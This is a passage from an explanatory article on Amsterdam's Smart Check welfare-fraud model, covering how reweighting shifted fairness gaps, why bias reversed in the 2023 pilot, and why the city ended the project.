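| Non-Western | 0.83 | 1.26 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 49.6%, so using other features as proxies for being non-Western no longer improves the model's fit to the weighted data. Reweighting is sensible if the original difference came from whom caseworkers chose to investigate. If the difference was real, the new scores will be too low for non-Western applicants and too high for Western ones.

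The repair worked on the city's own measure. The model was now about as likely to wrongly flag Western applicants as non-Western ones, and Dutch applicants as non-Dutch ones. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

Other gaps widened after the reweighting. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and that difference grew substantially. Full-time parents had already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that gap grew too. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Reweighting changes how the model uses every feature, so an auditor should recheck all the groups for which there is data, including those the repair was not meant to affect.

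### Must every gain have a cost?

Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off between measures "mathematically guaranteed". It argues that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, the gap in the share of people flagged, or both. That goes further than the theorems, which prove only that an imperfect system cannot equalise all these measures at once. They do not prove that a system with several large gaps must widen one to narrow another.

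Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random 20% of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap between the groups, in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
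| False negative rate | 14.8 | 3.0 |

Four gaps shrink, and the fifth stays the same because cancelling flags at random removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. This would be a bad policy, since it misses more applications that are worth investigating and treats people differently by nationality. But it shows that the wider gaps in Amsterdam resulted from the particular repair used there and were not mathematically inevitable. A more accurate model could have narrowed all five.

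### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Accounts conflict on how well the model otherwise performed. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

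Both could be right if they counted false positives differently. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and 42 of those flags are wrong, while the model flags 100 and 55 are wrong. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 60% to 55%, yet 13 more people face a needless check. One of the pilot's stated goals was to reduce the *proportion* of false positives, so the city may have been reporting that share.

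A direct comparison of the model with caseworkers would have helped. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with.

### Why the direction may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports thinks **the threshold** was too low, as one would expect when over half the cases in the training data were worth investigating. That explains why the model flagged too many people, and raising the threshold would have fixed it. It explains the reversal less well, because the pre-pilot also used ordinary applications, so a threshold that suited only the training data should have caused trouble there too.

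**Chance** is hard to rule out as an explanation. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 2.2-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 5.3 points. With the same 22% relative difference, the gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged roughly 18% of men or more. To reliably detect a gap between 10% and 12.2%, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex.

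The pre-pilot applications dated from the pandemic, and the people who applied for welfare in 2023 may have been different. If so, the mix of features among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants should also have changed, and the city could have checked this without investigating anyone.

**Changed labelling.** In the pre-pilot, experts reviewed flags knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants. In the pilot, enforcement staff made the same judgement about live cases. The pilot recorded more frequent wrong flags for Dutch people and women, the same two groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often before. That could be a coincidence, since two directions both match by chance one time in four. But if staff confirmed flags on foreign men more readily, fewer of those flags would count as mistakes, and the direction of the bias could reverse even though the model had not changed. Asking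 experts to relabel a sample from both periods, without knowing the applicants' nationality or sex, would have tested this.

The reweighting may also never have worked as well as it seemed to. Before the pilot, experts re-examined the people the first model had flagged. The reweighted model would have flagged some different people, and Lighthouse Reports does not explain how the city decided whether those new flags were right. If the city had no reviews of those people, the apparent equality before the pilot was partly guesswork.

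The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Chance and labelling seem the most worrying, because either could hide bias or make a fair model look biased.

### What the journalists could check

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them. The journalists received confusion matrices covering eight ways of dividing applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. They had to trust the city's numbers, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched internal reports.

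More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same, but small gaps are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

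The matrices also cover one attribute at a time, with separate tables for nationality and sex, so nobody can use them to test whether reweighting helped migrants overall but left migrant women worse off. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that this might happen.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added between 4,000 and 6,400 applications, about enough to tell whether a gap as large as the one between men and women was real. It would also have exposed those applicants to a model that was already flagging too many people.

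Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the City of Amsterdam announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom staff investigate. The random checks would also provide outcomes for people whom nobody suspected, which Smart Check's developers never had.
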